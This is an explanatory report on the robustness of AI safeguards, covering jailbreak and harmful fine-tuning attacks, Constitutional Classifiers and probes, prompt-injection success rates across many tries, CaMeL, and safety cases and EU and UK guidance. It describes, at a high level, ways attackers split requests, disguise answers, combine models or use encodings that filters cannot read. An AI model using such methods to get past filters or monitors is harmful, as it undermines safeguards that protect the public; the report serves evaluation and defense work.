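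The researchers conclude that most of the safeguards delay an attack. But the delay often seems short, since in most of their runs harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, at about the same stage as in the unprotected model. Each run used a single random seed, which is a weakness given what Qi and colleagues found.

One safeguard, VAA, held on one model, Zephyr-7B, whose harmfulness score never exceeded 0.069 at any learning rate. But the protected model was much less capable even before the attack, averaging 0.425 on four general tests compared with 0.664 for the unprotected version. Some other attacks succeeded only by damaging the model. CTRAP is meant to make a model useless if someone trains it to be harmful, but on Zephyr, harmfulness still rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while general ability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501.

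An attacker who has the weights doesn't need to fine-tune the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested safeguards against harmful fine-tuning using well-known attacks that involve no fine-tuning. Success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the case. The models had learned harmful knowledge before the safeguards were added, so the attacker only had to extract it. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* makes the same criticism, and points out that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompt or internal representations, which takes far fewer resources than retraining it.

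## Have the safeguards on deployed frontier models become harder to break?

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can put filters around it, watch for attacks and fix weaknesses as people find them. The best-guarded of these models have become much harder to jailbreak, at least for requests about biological weapons. The clearest evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that works with leading companies to test their safeguards. It measures how long its experts take to find a *universal jailbreak*, a single attack that works across a range of malicious requests. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes to break and the second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long.

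Expert time directly measures the work factor. A success rate would not have shown the improvement, because both attacks worked about equally well once the experts had found them. A score that recorded only whether each system could be broken would not have shown it either, because the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

The two times measure different kinds of work. The expert broke the first system by looking up a publicly known weakness and applying it, but had to invent a new attack for the second. Anyone who got hold of that attack afterwards could probably use it in minutes, until the company fixed the weakness. The 7 hours therefore measure how long the first discovery took, and later attackers would need that long only if the company keeps finding and blocking published attacks. The 7 hours are also an expert's time, and the institute expects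 that a novice would need far longer.

Progress has been uneven. Some systems released at about the same time were broken by basic jailbreaks that anyone could find. The institute often found it much easier to break the same model on subjects other than biology, and some malicious requests got an answer without a jailbreak. It attributes the differences mostly to how much effort each company put into its defenses.

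### Later tests of expert effort

The figures from 2026 mostly concern cyberattacks, so they don't extend the biological series. The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version.

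OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for jailbreaks in the next model, GPT-5.6, according to Forkast. The institute still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card (its published report of the model's test results). OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

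Testers have had less success against Anthropic's recent models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports that a contractor, Trajectory Labs, worked for about 74 hours, sent over 6,500 requests and found no universal jailbreak. An automated attacker built by another company, Gray Swan, got useful information on only 2 of 200 harmful or sensitive questions.

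Trajectory Labs got working exploits in four sessions by splitting the job into pieces that each looked permissible and using a second, weaker model for the critical steps. Anthropic expects weaker models could have done about as well without Fable 5.1. If so, the testers gained little by getting past the safeguards, but the card doesn't include a measurement of this. A test that allows only one model at a time doesn't cover an attacker who combines models this way.

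A fix for one known attack is weaker evidence than any of these searches. In June 2026, a jailbreak technique prompted US export controls that took Anthropic's Fable 5 out of service. The model returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Even for this one technique, up to 1% of attempts may get through, so an attacker's chance of success grows with repeated tries, although the provider of a hosted service may notice the failed attempts and close the account.

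### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's main defense against universal jailbreaks is a set of filters called Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a written description of which content is harmful and which is acceptable. Language models use it to generate large numbers of training examples for the filters, and the developer can revise it when new threats appear. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original design, in which one filter reads the user's prompt and another reads the answer as the model writes it.

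People attacked this system for over 3,700 hours and found only one fully successful jailbreak, according to the UK AI Security Institute. But the filters increased computation by 23% and blocked 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes further testing at Anthropic that exposed a weakness in the design. Each filter checked only part of the conversation, so attackers could break up a forbidden request to make the prompt look harmless, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the prompt. These attacks also made the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another. The gap between those two results worried the researchers because it suggests that a better attack could preserve even more of the model's ability.

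Their new system works in three steps:

1. A linear probe scores the conversation as the model writes. The probe is a weighted sum of the model's own internal signals, so it needs almost no extra computation.
2. If the score passes a threshold, as it does for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate classifier reads the prompt and the answer together.
3. The system combines the two scores and blocks the answer if the result is too high.

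The combined score is

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Combining the probe and the classifier works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes. It also takes little compute. For a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe would take about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion operations.

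To compare designs, the researchers paid people to attack each one with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack succeeded on a question if the answer met at least half as many grading criteria as an unguarded model's answer. The researchers classed an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight.

| Design | Attackers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computation (2025 design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
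| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate filters for prompt and answer (2025 design) | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a filter (final system) | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and certain. The drop in false refusals is smaller than the headline fall from 0.38% to 0.05%, because this team's own version of the 2025 design had a false refusal rate of only 0.073%.

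The case for greater robustness rests on few events. At the old design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The three newer designs together had 8 in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate, which is better evidence that reading the whole exchange helps. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the designs guarded different Claude models and the questions and prize rules changed. Cunningham and colleagues think the choice of model mattered little, because earlier work had found that a system's robustness depends mostly on the strength of its filters.

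The attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no attack got the system to answer all eight questions. Four attacks had got the 2025 design to answer all eight, after an average of 27 hours.

For the third design, the finding of "no universal jailbreak" depended on who was looking. Nobody in the paid program found an attack that got the system to answer all eight questions. Experts outside the program then found universal jailbreaks for the same system, with considerable effort and automated tools. The UK AI Security Institute has also developed a fully automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers that uses only whether the system blocked each input. It believes this is the first automated attack to succeed against them. The thousands of hours people spent attacking the filters are good evidence of how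 the filters hold up against manual attacks, but they could not show how the filters would hold up against automated ones.

### Prompt injection by number of tries

In a US government test of agent hijacking in January 2025, new attacks and repeated attempts both raised the success rate of prompt injection. Some system cards now give success rates for several numbers of attempts, and the rates vary widely by task. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave a success rate of zero in a coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the agent operated a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

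The September card for Fable 5.1 includes a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the UK institute, its US counterpart and several model developers. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 planted texts, which Gray Swan selected from public contests because they worked on many models. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once.

| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 15 tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
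| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The order stays the same, but the gap between the two Fable models grows from 0.5 to 5.5 percentage points. From the one-try results alone, a reader could easily have thought all three models were equal. Among other developers' models, the best result after 15 tries was 9.2%, for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most were between 24% and 53%.

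The lead is wide, and Gray Swan, not Anthropic, measured it. But the attacks were static, and the test conditions differed slightly. The Claude models ran without their special protection against prompt injection but with their other filters on, while Gray Swan apparently tested competitors' models through their public services, with whatever safeguards those include.

Newer models don't improve on every test. Anthropic released Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 in June 2026. Mythos 5 had the best result up to then on Gray Swan's benchmark, but it scored between two older models on Anthropic's coding and computer-use tests.

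### A stronger attacker on the same 40 tasks

Anthropic also uses Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which improves its planted texts through search and reinforcement learning. Shade gets 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios. In September Anthropic published results for the usual version of Shade and for a stronger one, which Gray Swan trained for longer on more varied attacks. Anthropic also tested each model with prompt-injection probes, which check incoming material before the model acts on it. Each cell below shows the share of tries that succeeded, then the number of scenarios with at least one success. All the models used step-by-step reasoning.

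| Model | Usual attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, with probes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3%, 7 | 19.5%, 36 | 15.8%, 35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7%, 27 | 90.9%, 40 | 18.2%, 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3%, 31 | 56.9%, 38 | 12.8%, 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7%, 31 | 86.9%, 40 | 34.1%, 39 |

Opus 5 looks safer than Fable 5.1 against the usual attacker but much less safe than Fable 5.1 against the stronger one.

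The differences shrink as the attacker gets more tries. Without probes, a single try by the stronger attacker succeeds on Opus 5 more than four times as often as on Sonnet 5, but after 200 tries it has broken all 40 scenarios on Opus 5 and 36 on Sonnet 5. Adding probes cut the success rate per try on Opus 5 from 91% to 18%, yet the attacker still broke every scenario after 200 tries. The probes therefore make a large difference against an attacker who gets one chance, such as someone who plants text on a page that the agent visits once, but very little against one who can try 200 times.

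Anthropic calls this a very permissive test, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios it was tested on, and real attackers don't usually know exactly what they will face. But the usual attacker was also weaker than it could have been, because Gray Swan trained it against earlier Claude models and then ran it on the new ones unchanged.

### Which model was the attacker breaking?

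The results for Fable 5.1 mostly describe the older Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead when a filter flags a request to Fable 5.1 as a possible cyberattack. Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the responses in the test with the usual attacker and about 64% in the test with the stronger one. All of the stronger attacker's successes came from Opus 4.8's responses, so the overall success rate of 56.9% means that nearly 90% of the requests that reached Opus 4.8 succeeded.

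Fable 5.1 itself answered 369 requests from the usual attacker and 2,826 from the stronger one, and resisted them all. This is encouraging, but it answered only the requests the filter let through, which may have been easier to resist. The filter, meant to prevent misuse by the user, seems to have made the agent more exposed to hijacking by a third party. The effect isn't general, since passing requests to the older model made no difference on Gray Swan's benchmark.

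The fallback also makes it hard to follow one model over time. Digital Applied (2026), a company that summarized the June card, reports that adaptive attacks in coding succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. In September, the rate for Fable 5 was 9.7%. The September tests were the first of their kind to include the fallback, and Opus 4.8 gave 99% of the responses listed under Fable 5. But 9.7% is also well above Opus 4.8's June rate of 2.09%, so the test had probably changed in other ways too.

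Computer use shows the clearest improvement. In September, two of Shade's 2,800 tries on Fable 5.1 succeeded (0.07%), each in a different one of the 14 scenarios. Opus 4.6's February rates of 78.6% and 57.1% correspond to 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so Anthropic may have used the same scenarios both times. The attacker and settings may have differed, but the fall from 17.8% to 0.07% per try is too large to be chance.

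### Does a more capable model resist better?

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a large public contest on Gray Swan's online platform, where people attacked AI agents for prize money. In one example, a user gets an assistant to open and reveal another patient's medical records. The contest covered many kinds of harm, and the organizers kept adding successful attacks to their benchmarks.

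The UK AI Security Institute compared each model's resistance to attacks from this contest with its score on GPQA, a test of advanced scientific knowledge. The R² was 0.097, so differences in capability account for about 10% of the differences in resistance. The institute found no strong evidence that more capable systems resist attacks better even without extra safeguards, which it had thought possible.

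The capability-gap curve from Panfilov and colleagues seems to conflict with the contest result, because it shows stronger targets resisting a given attacker better. The two results can both hold, since the contest attacks came from people, and differences in safety training between companies could hide a modest benefit from capability. A low R² means that capability is a poor predictor of which model is safer, but it doesn't rule out an effect.

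A model's capability can even help an attacker. The institute gives the example of an attacker communicating with a model in a language or code that the model can interpret but the weaker filter monitoring it cannot.

### Separating size from training and filters

Companies rarely change only one thing between releases. A new release may be larger, have better safety training and come with new filters, and developers generally don't publish the sizes of their leading models. A fall in attack success therefore can't show that size was the reason. Comparisons that hold the model fixed are more informative.

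Anthropic sells one such pair, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, which are the same underlying model. Anthropic confirms this for the newest versions, released in November, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while approved organizations can get Mythos with looser ones. On cyberattack tests, Fable 5.1's filters send so many requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, that Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like it. Because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the whole difference between them on those tests comes from the safeguards.

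The prompt-injection probes give a second comparison of this kind. Against the stronger coding attacker, they reduced the success rate per try by 73 percentage points on Opus 5 and 53 on Fable 5, but by only 4 on Sonnet 5, which was already much more resistant. With the probes, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 look about equally safe, at 18% and 16%, but their success rates are 71 points apart without them.

Attack success can also change with reasoning while the model stays the same, but the effect is mixed. Against the stronger attacker without probes, reasoning cut the attack success rate on Sonnet 5 from 40% to 19%, but the rate on Opus 5 rose from 85% to 91%. In computer use, reasoning cut the rate on Opus 5 from 3.6% to 0.2%.

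More capable models do not consistently resist attacks better. Anthropic ranks its Opus and Mythos models above Sonnet 5 in capability, yet Sonnet 5 resisted best in coding without probes. It also did best in Anthropic's test of web-browsing agents. Without safeguards, 0.3% of attack attempts succeeded against Sonnet 5, 2.1% against Opus 5, 2.6% against Fable 5.1 and 6.0% against Fable 5. The fallback to Opus 4.8 explains most of the successes against Fable 5.1, but Opus 5 also did worse than Sonnet 5. In computer use with reasoning, however, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 did better than Sonnet 5.

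With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, the four models performed almost equally well in the browser test. Across 1,100 tries on each model, only one attack succeeded, against Fable 5. But these attacks were also static. Professional red-teamers had written them while testing the older Opus 4.7, and nobody had adapted them to the newer models.

Differences between companies are larger still. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four leading models under the same conditions and estimated the cost of finding a jailbreak that reliably gets help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the costs differed by more than a factor of 100. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. Since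 all four were leading models, size or general ability is unlikely to explain so large a gap. A more plausible explanation is how much each company had invested in safeguards.

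## How should a claim about safety and scale be limited and tested?

A claim that a defense holds across model sizes is accurate only for the attacks that the testers ran. Readers can judge how far it reaches if it gives six details:

- Sizes: which models the testers attacked, and whether the developer trained them all in the same way.
- Attackers: each attack method, what the attacker could see, and how capable any attacking model was.
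- Budgets: the smallest and largest number of tries or amount of computation, with results in between.
- Upper bound: the highest true success rate that fits the results, usually at 95% confidence, as well as the measured rate.
- Adaptation: whether the attacker adjusted the attack to each size, or developed it on one model and reused it on the others.
- Expiry: the event after which nobody should rely on the claim, such as the release of a stronger public model or the discovery of a new class of attack.

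Adaptation matters because attacks usually work best on the model the attacker developed them on, as Jain and colleagues found when they replayed successful attack texts. If a tester develops an attack on a 7-billion-parameter model and replays it on smaller ones, the smaller models may look safer than they are.

Outsiders should be able to check whether the expiry event has happened. For example, the best attacking model in the study by Panfilov and colleagues scored 0.62 on the MMLU-Pro exam, so a claim based on that attacker could expire once a public model scores higher. That claim would have expired immediately, because some of the study's targets were public models with higher scores.

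### Rewriting a loose claim

Suppose a developer looks at the measurements that Ehghaghi and colleagues made on Qwen2.5 and writes, "The defense is stable from 0.5B to 7B." The defense is the refusal training that these models come with. The sentence is roughly true for the template attack, JailBroken, but only because that attack succeeded almost every time at every size. For the gradient search, GCG, it is false. The measurements would support this version:

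We tested the refusal training of Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 200 HarmBench requests. Randomly chosen jailbreak templates got past it within ten queries on 99%, 98% and 94% of the requests, respectively. Ten steps of GCG, run separately on each model, succeeded on 99%, 81% and 73%. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the answers. Neither attack was designed for this defense. The results don't cover larger models, longer attacks or other model families.

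This version of the claim leaves out PAIR, the third attack, because PAIR's judge didn't see the original request. It could include that the computation needed for 50% success rose 2.8-fold for the templates and 20-fold for GCG, partly because larger models take more computation to query. A claim that success rates are low would need an expiry event, but this one doesn't, because a better attacker can't undo successes that have already happened.

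The published 95% intervals for these rates extend at most two percentage points either way, which seems too narrow to account for which requests were chosen. If the 200 requests are a sample from a much larger population, a different 200 could change the 73% rate by up to about six points.

### A grid of sizes, budgets and attackers

A tester who wants to make a broader claim needs several sizes, several attackers and a range of budgets. One possible grid runs each of these attackers against at least four sizes from the same model family:

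| Attacker | Range of budgets | Adjusted to each size? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List of published jailbreaks | One try each | No |
| Random alterations (best-of-N) | 1 to 10,000 tries | No |
| Attacking model that sees the replies | 1 to 1,000 tries | Yes |
| Gradient search with several starting strings | 10 to 500 steps | Yes |
| People who know how the defense works | 1 to 40 hours | Yes |

The same attackers should also attack each model without the defense. Otherwise a score of zero may only mean that the attack was weak, as it did for GPT-5 Mini in the tests by Nasr and colleagues.

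Testing a range of budgets takes little extra work. If the tester records which try succeeds first, a run of 10,000 tries also gives the result for every smaller number of tries. The run should continue after the first reported success, in case a person later rejects that success.

The tester can then compare how fast success rises with budget at each size. Suppose that after B tries, the odds of success are 0.01 × B^0.5 against a small model and 0.001 × B against a large one:

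| Tries | Small model | Large model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 91% |

With 100 tries, the tester would see a level line and conclude that size makes no difference. In fact the large model is safer below 100 tries and less safe above. If the logarithm of the odds is a straight line for each model, with slope a and value b at one try, the lines cross where

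log₁₀ B = (b_small − b_large) / (a_large − a_small)

Here that gives (−2 + 3)/(1 − 0.5) = 2, or 100 tries. Real curves bend, so the tester should measure on both sides of a suspected crossing instead of calculating it from measurements on one side.

Averaging success rates over different attacks is misleading. If four attacks never succeed and a fifth succeeds 90% of the time, the average is 18%, but an attacker who knows all five will use the fifth. Adding ten more useless attacks would lower the average to 6% without making the model any safer. For each model size and budget, the tester should therefore report the success rate of the best attack.

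Pooling the trials causes a similar problem. Suppose the grid has 60 combinations of size, budget and attacker, with 100 independent trials of each and no successes. The 95% upper bound on the average success rate across all 6,000 trials is about 0.05%, but the true rate for any one combination could still be 3%. The highest of the 60 separate 95% bounds is a valid 95% bound for the worst combination. It needs no correction for the number of combinations, because it can be too low only if the worst combination's own bound is too low, which happens at most 5% of the time. A tester who searches the grid for differences between sizes does need a correction, since about three in 60 comparisons will look significant by chance.

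Once developers know the attacks in a grid, they can train against them. Nasr and colleagues warn against treating their own attacks as a target for defenses. One precaution is to hide an attack method from the developers until the final test. This can reveal gaps like the one in the FAR.AI study, where classifiers that withstood a string at the end of the text failed when the string was at the start.

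### Between and beyond the tested points

Readers can safely estimate an attacker's success rate for a number of tries between two tested ones. If an attacker succeeds on 20% of requests within 100 tries and 30% within 1,000, the rate at 300 tries must lie between 20% and 30%, because more tries can't undo a success.

Estimating results for an untested size is riskier, because attack success needn't change steadily with size. An estimate is reasonable when the sizes on either side are close, the developer trained all the models in the same way, and the attacker adapted to each one. Even then, the estimate depends on the assumed curve. GCG succeeded on 99% of requests against the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 73% against the 7-billion one. A straight line between these rates, with size on a logarithmic scale, gives 81% at 3 billion parameters, which matches the measurement. With the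 same size scale, a straight line between the logarithms of the odds of success gives 90%. Chance differences between training runs add uncertainty.

Extending a trend to larger models is riskier still. Canale proves that doing so can produce a systematic error when the cost of making a model safe has several parts that grow at different rates. If each part r costs a_r N^(α_r) for a model of size N, the slope of the total cost on logarithmic axes is the average of the exponents α_r, weighted by each part's share of the cost. As N grows, the parts with the largest exponents make up more of the total, so the slope rises. Its rate of change with ln N equals the weighted variance of the exponents, which is never negative.

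For example, suppose the total computation required is 10 N^0.3 + N^1.2, with N in billions of parameters. It rises from 11 at 1 billion to about 36 at 10 billion. A single power law fitted to those two points would predict about 117 at 100 billion, but the true value is 291. Canale found signs of this pattern in Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The computation needed to train away risky dispositions that the models expressed grew as N^0.48 overall, but the exponent rose towards 1 among the largest models. Canale also notes that most published comparisons of safety across sizes cover only two to five sizes from one family, which is too few to detect much curvature.

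Testers can't use statistics to extrapolate to a new attacker. A confidence interval describes what would happen if they drew more cases by the same procedure. With ten million requests, they could measure the GCG attack's success rate almost exactly and still know nothing about a method nobody had invented yet. Future attackers aren't a random sample of the attackers in the test, because they can study the defense and choose a method the testers overlooked.

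Tests with human attackers are a limited exception. If a tester picks 300 people at random from a large pool and all of them fail, the next person from that pool has at most about a 1% chance of succeeding. That estimate stops applying as soon as someone publishes a better attack method. Nasr and colleagues conclude that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

### What guarantees add

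A mathematical guarantee can cover attackers that nobody has tested, because it limits what any input of a certain kind can do. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave one for image classifiers in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and uses the most common answer. A small change to the image barely shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority. If a noisy copy gets the winning answer with probability p, and the noise has standard deviation σ, no change smaller than

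R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Since the defender estimates p from a sample, the guarantee holds with high confidence, such as 99.9%, and not with certainty.

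The proof works for a classifier of any size, though the defender has to measure p again for each model and image. The guarantee doesn't cover changes larger than the radius R. Cohen and colleagues classified 49% of ImageNet test images correctly with a guarantee at R = 0.5. An ImageNet picture has about 150,000 pixel values, so changing every value by one step out of 255 moves the image a distance of about 1.5, three times that radius.

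Language has no obvious equivalent of this radius, because attackers face no natural limit on how much text they add, as Pandya and colleagues point out. A tester also can't check every possibility, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^125 different strings of just 25 tokens.

For agents, a developer can instead restrict what planted text is able to cause, even if it completely fools a model. Debenedetti and colleagues did this with CaMeL, which they describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025):

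1. One model sees the user's request but no untrusted text, and writes a short program to carry out the task.
2. A second model reads the untrusted text and extracts the information that the program needs. It can't use any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before each action.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send meeting notes to Bob, whose address is in an email. Instructions planted in that email can't make the agent delete files, because the program contains no such step. But they might trick the second model into returning the attacker's address instead of Bob's. A rule can then stop the agent from sending private notes to an address from an untrusted source, or require the user's approval first.

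The protection comes from the ordinary software, so it doesn't weaken if a larger model is easier to fool. But it depends on correct rules and on users who read what they approve. Planted text can still distort an answer, so if the user only wants a summary of the email, the attacker may be able to make that summary false.

### How much cost is enough?

Most defenses have no such guarantee, so someone has to decide how hard they should be to break. Under the strict standard of Nasr and colleagues, a defense fails if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. Under the work-factor standard of Ehghaghi and colleagues, a defense is good enough if breaking it costs realistic attackers more than they would gain.

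The two standards disagree less about that 24-hour example than they seem to. Running 100 graphics processors for a day costs $7,200, assuming $3 an hour for each. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) defines a novice attacker as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Many such novices could afford the computation, though they might lack the skill or the access to the model's weights.

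A work-factor estimate reflects only the cheapest attack that the testers tried, so the true minimum cost may be much lower. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test attacks adapted to particular defenses. The cost per attacker also falls when attackers share their methods. If one person spends $7,200 to find a jailbreak and 1,000 people use it, the average cost is $7.20 per person.

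The strict standard suits decisions that a developer can't reverse, especially publishing a model's weights. Attackers can then work in private for as long as they like, and the developer can't fix the copies they already have. The standard also suits agents for which a single successful attack would be intolerable, and research papers that claim a defense works.

The work-factor standard suits hosted services, where the provider can ban accounts and fix weaknesses, so attackers have to keep putting in new effort. It also helps a developer choose between two imperfect versions of a product or decide whether another filter is worth adding. For fraud and spam, where each success earns the attacker little, even a moderate increase in cost may remove the profit.

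### From attacker effort to a safety case

Developers can use a *safety case* to connect attacker effort to a decision about release. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines a safety case, following a UK defence standard, as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". In the simplest kind, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to cause the harm. Once a model is capable enough, the developer has to argue that its safeguards work.

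Clymer and colleagues wrote an example of the second kind, for a hypothetical assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents how people might cause the harm.
2. Members of a red team try to get the requests answered. For each member, the developer plots the requests fulfilled against the time spent.
3. The developer adds time for account bans. Nobody loses an account during the main test, but the red team learns when a ban would have happened, and a separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks.
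4. A risk model combines these times with estimates of how much the assistant would help and how long novices would persist. The result is the extra harm to expect from releasing the assistant.

The developer releases the assistant only if this extra harm is below a threshold. The red team then keeps searching, using new jailbreaks from social media and black markets. The developer must respond before the estimated risk crosses the threshold. Clymer and colleagues assume a response takes a month, a figure they call an arbitrary placeholder. The estimate must therefore hold a month ahead, even if the safeguards suddenly stop working.

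This is the most complete way yet of turning a work factor into a decision, but some of its inputs are weak. The estimates rely partly on surveys of experts. The red team must be more competent on average than real novices, and the model must behave as it would in normal use. The developer must also show separately that the assistant adds no risk of the same class through more skilled attackers. The UK researchers who worked on the example expect developers to keep revising such a case as people discover new jailbreaks and models become more capable, according to the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*.

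### Official guidance

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, ideally with the attackers and assumptions in view.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep attackers out and those that keep the other safeguards effective over time.
3. Gather evidence from red-teaming, existing datasets and automated attacks, and involve third parties.
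4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

The first step covers most of what a limited claim should include about attackers, and the fourth helps a developer notice when the claim is out of date. But the steps don't set a maximum success rate or minimum budget for attacks, so two developers could follow them and produce results that can't be compared.

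The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), applies to the most advanced models. Signing the Code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the signatories, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

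Signatories to the Code commit to safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", with jailbreaks and harmful fine-tuning as examples. When they test what a model can do, they must match the skill of the people likely to misuse it. When they test safeguards, they must consider how likely the safeguards are to become less effective. They also need a safety margin that allows for attackers getting around the safeguards and for tests that fail to bring out everything the model can do. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations and usually requires independent outside testers.

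It also requires signatories to report expiry events before release, meaning the foreseeable conditions under which their case for acceptable risk would no longer hold. They must update the report if one of those conditions occurs, after a serious incident, after a material change such as new tools or more computation when the model is used, or when new findings undermine the earlier tests. For their most capable models, they must update it at least every six months, with some exceptions.

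Like the UK principles, the Code sets no numerical limit on attack success and doesn't require tests at several sizes. Samwald and colleagues do limit how far a developer can carry a result from one model to another. A developer may skip outside testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The new model must not score materially higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must know of no difference, including in the safeguards, that could materially increase the risk. A developer therefore can't rely on tests of a small model to release a much more capable one, but it can rely on a large model's tests to release a smaller one, unless the smaller model's weaker refusals would materially increase the risk.
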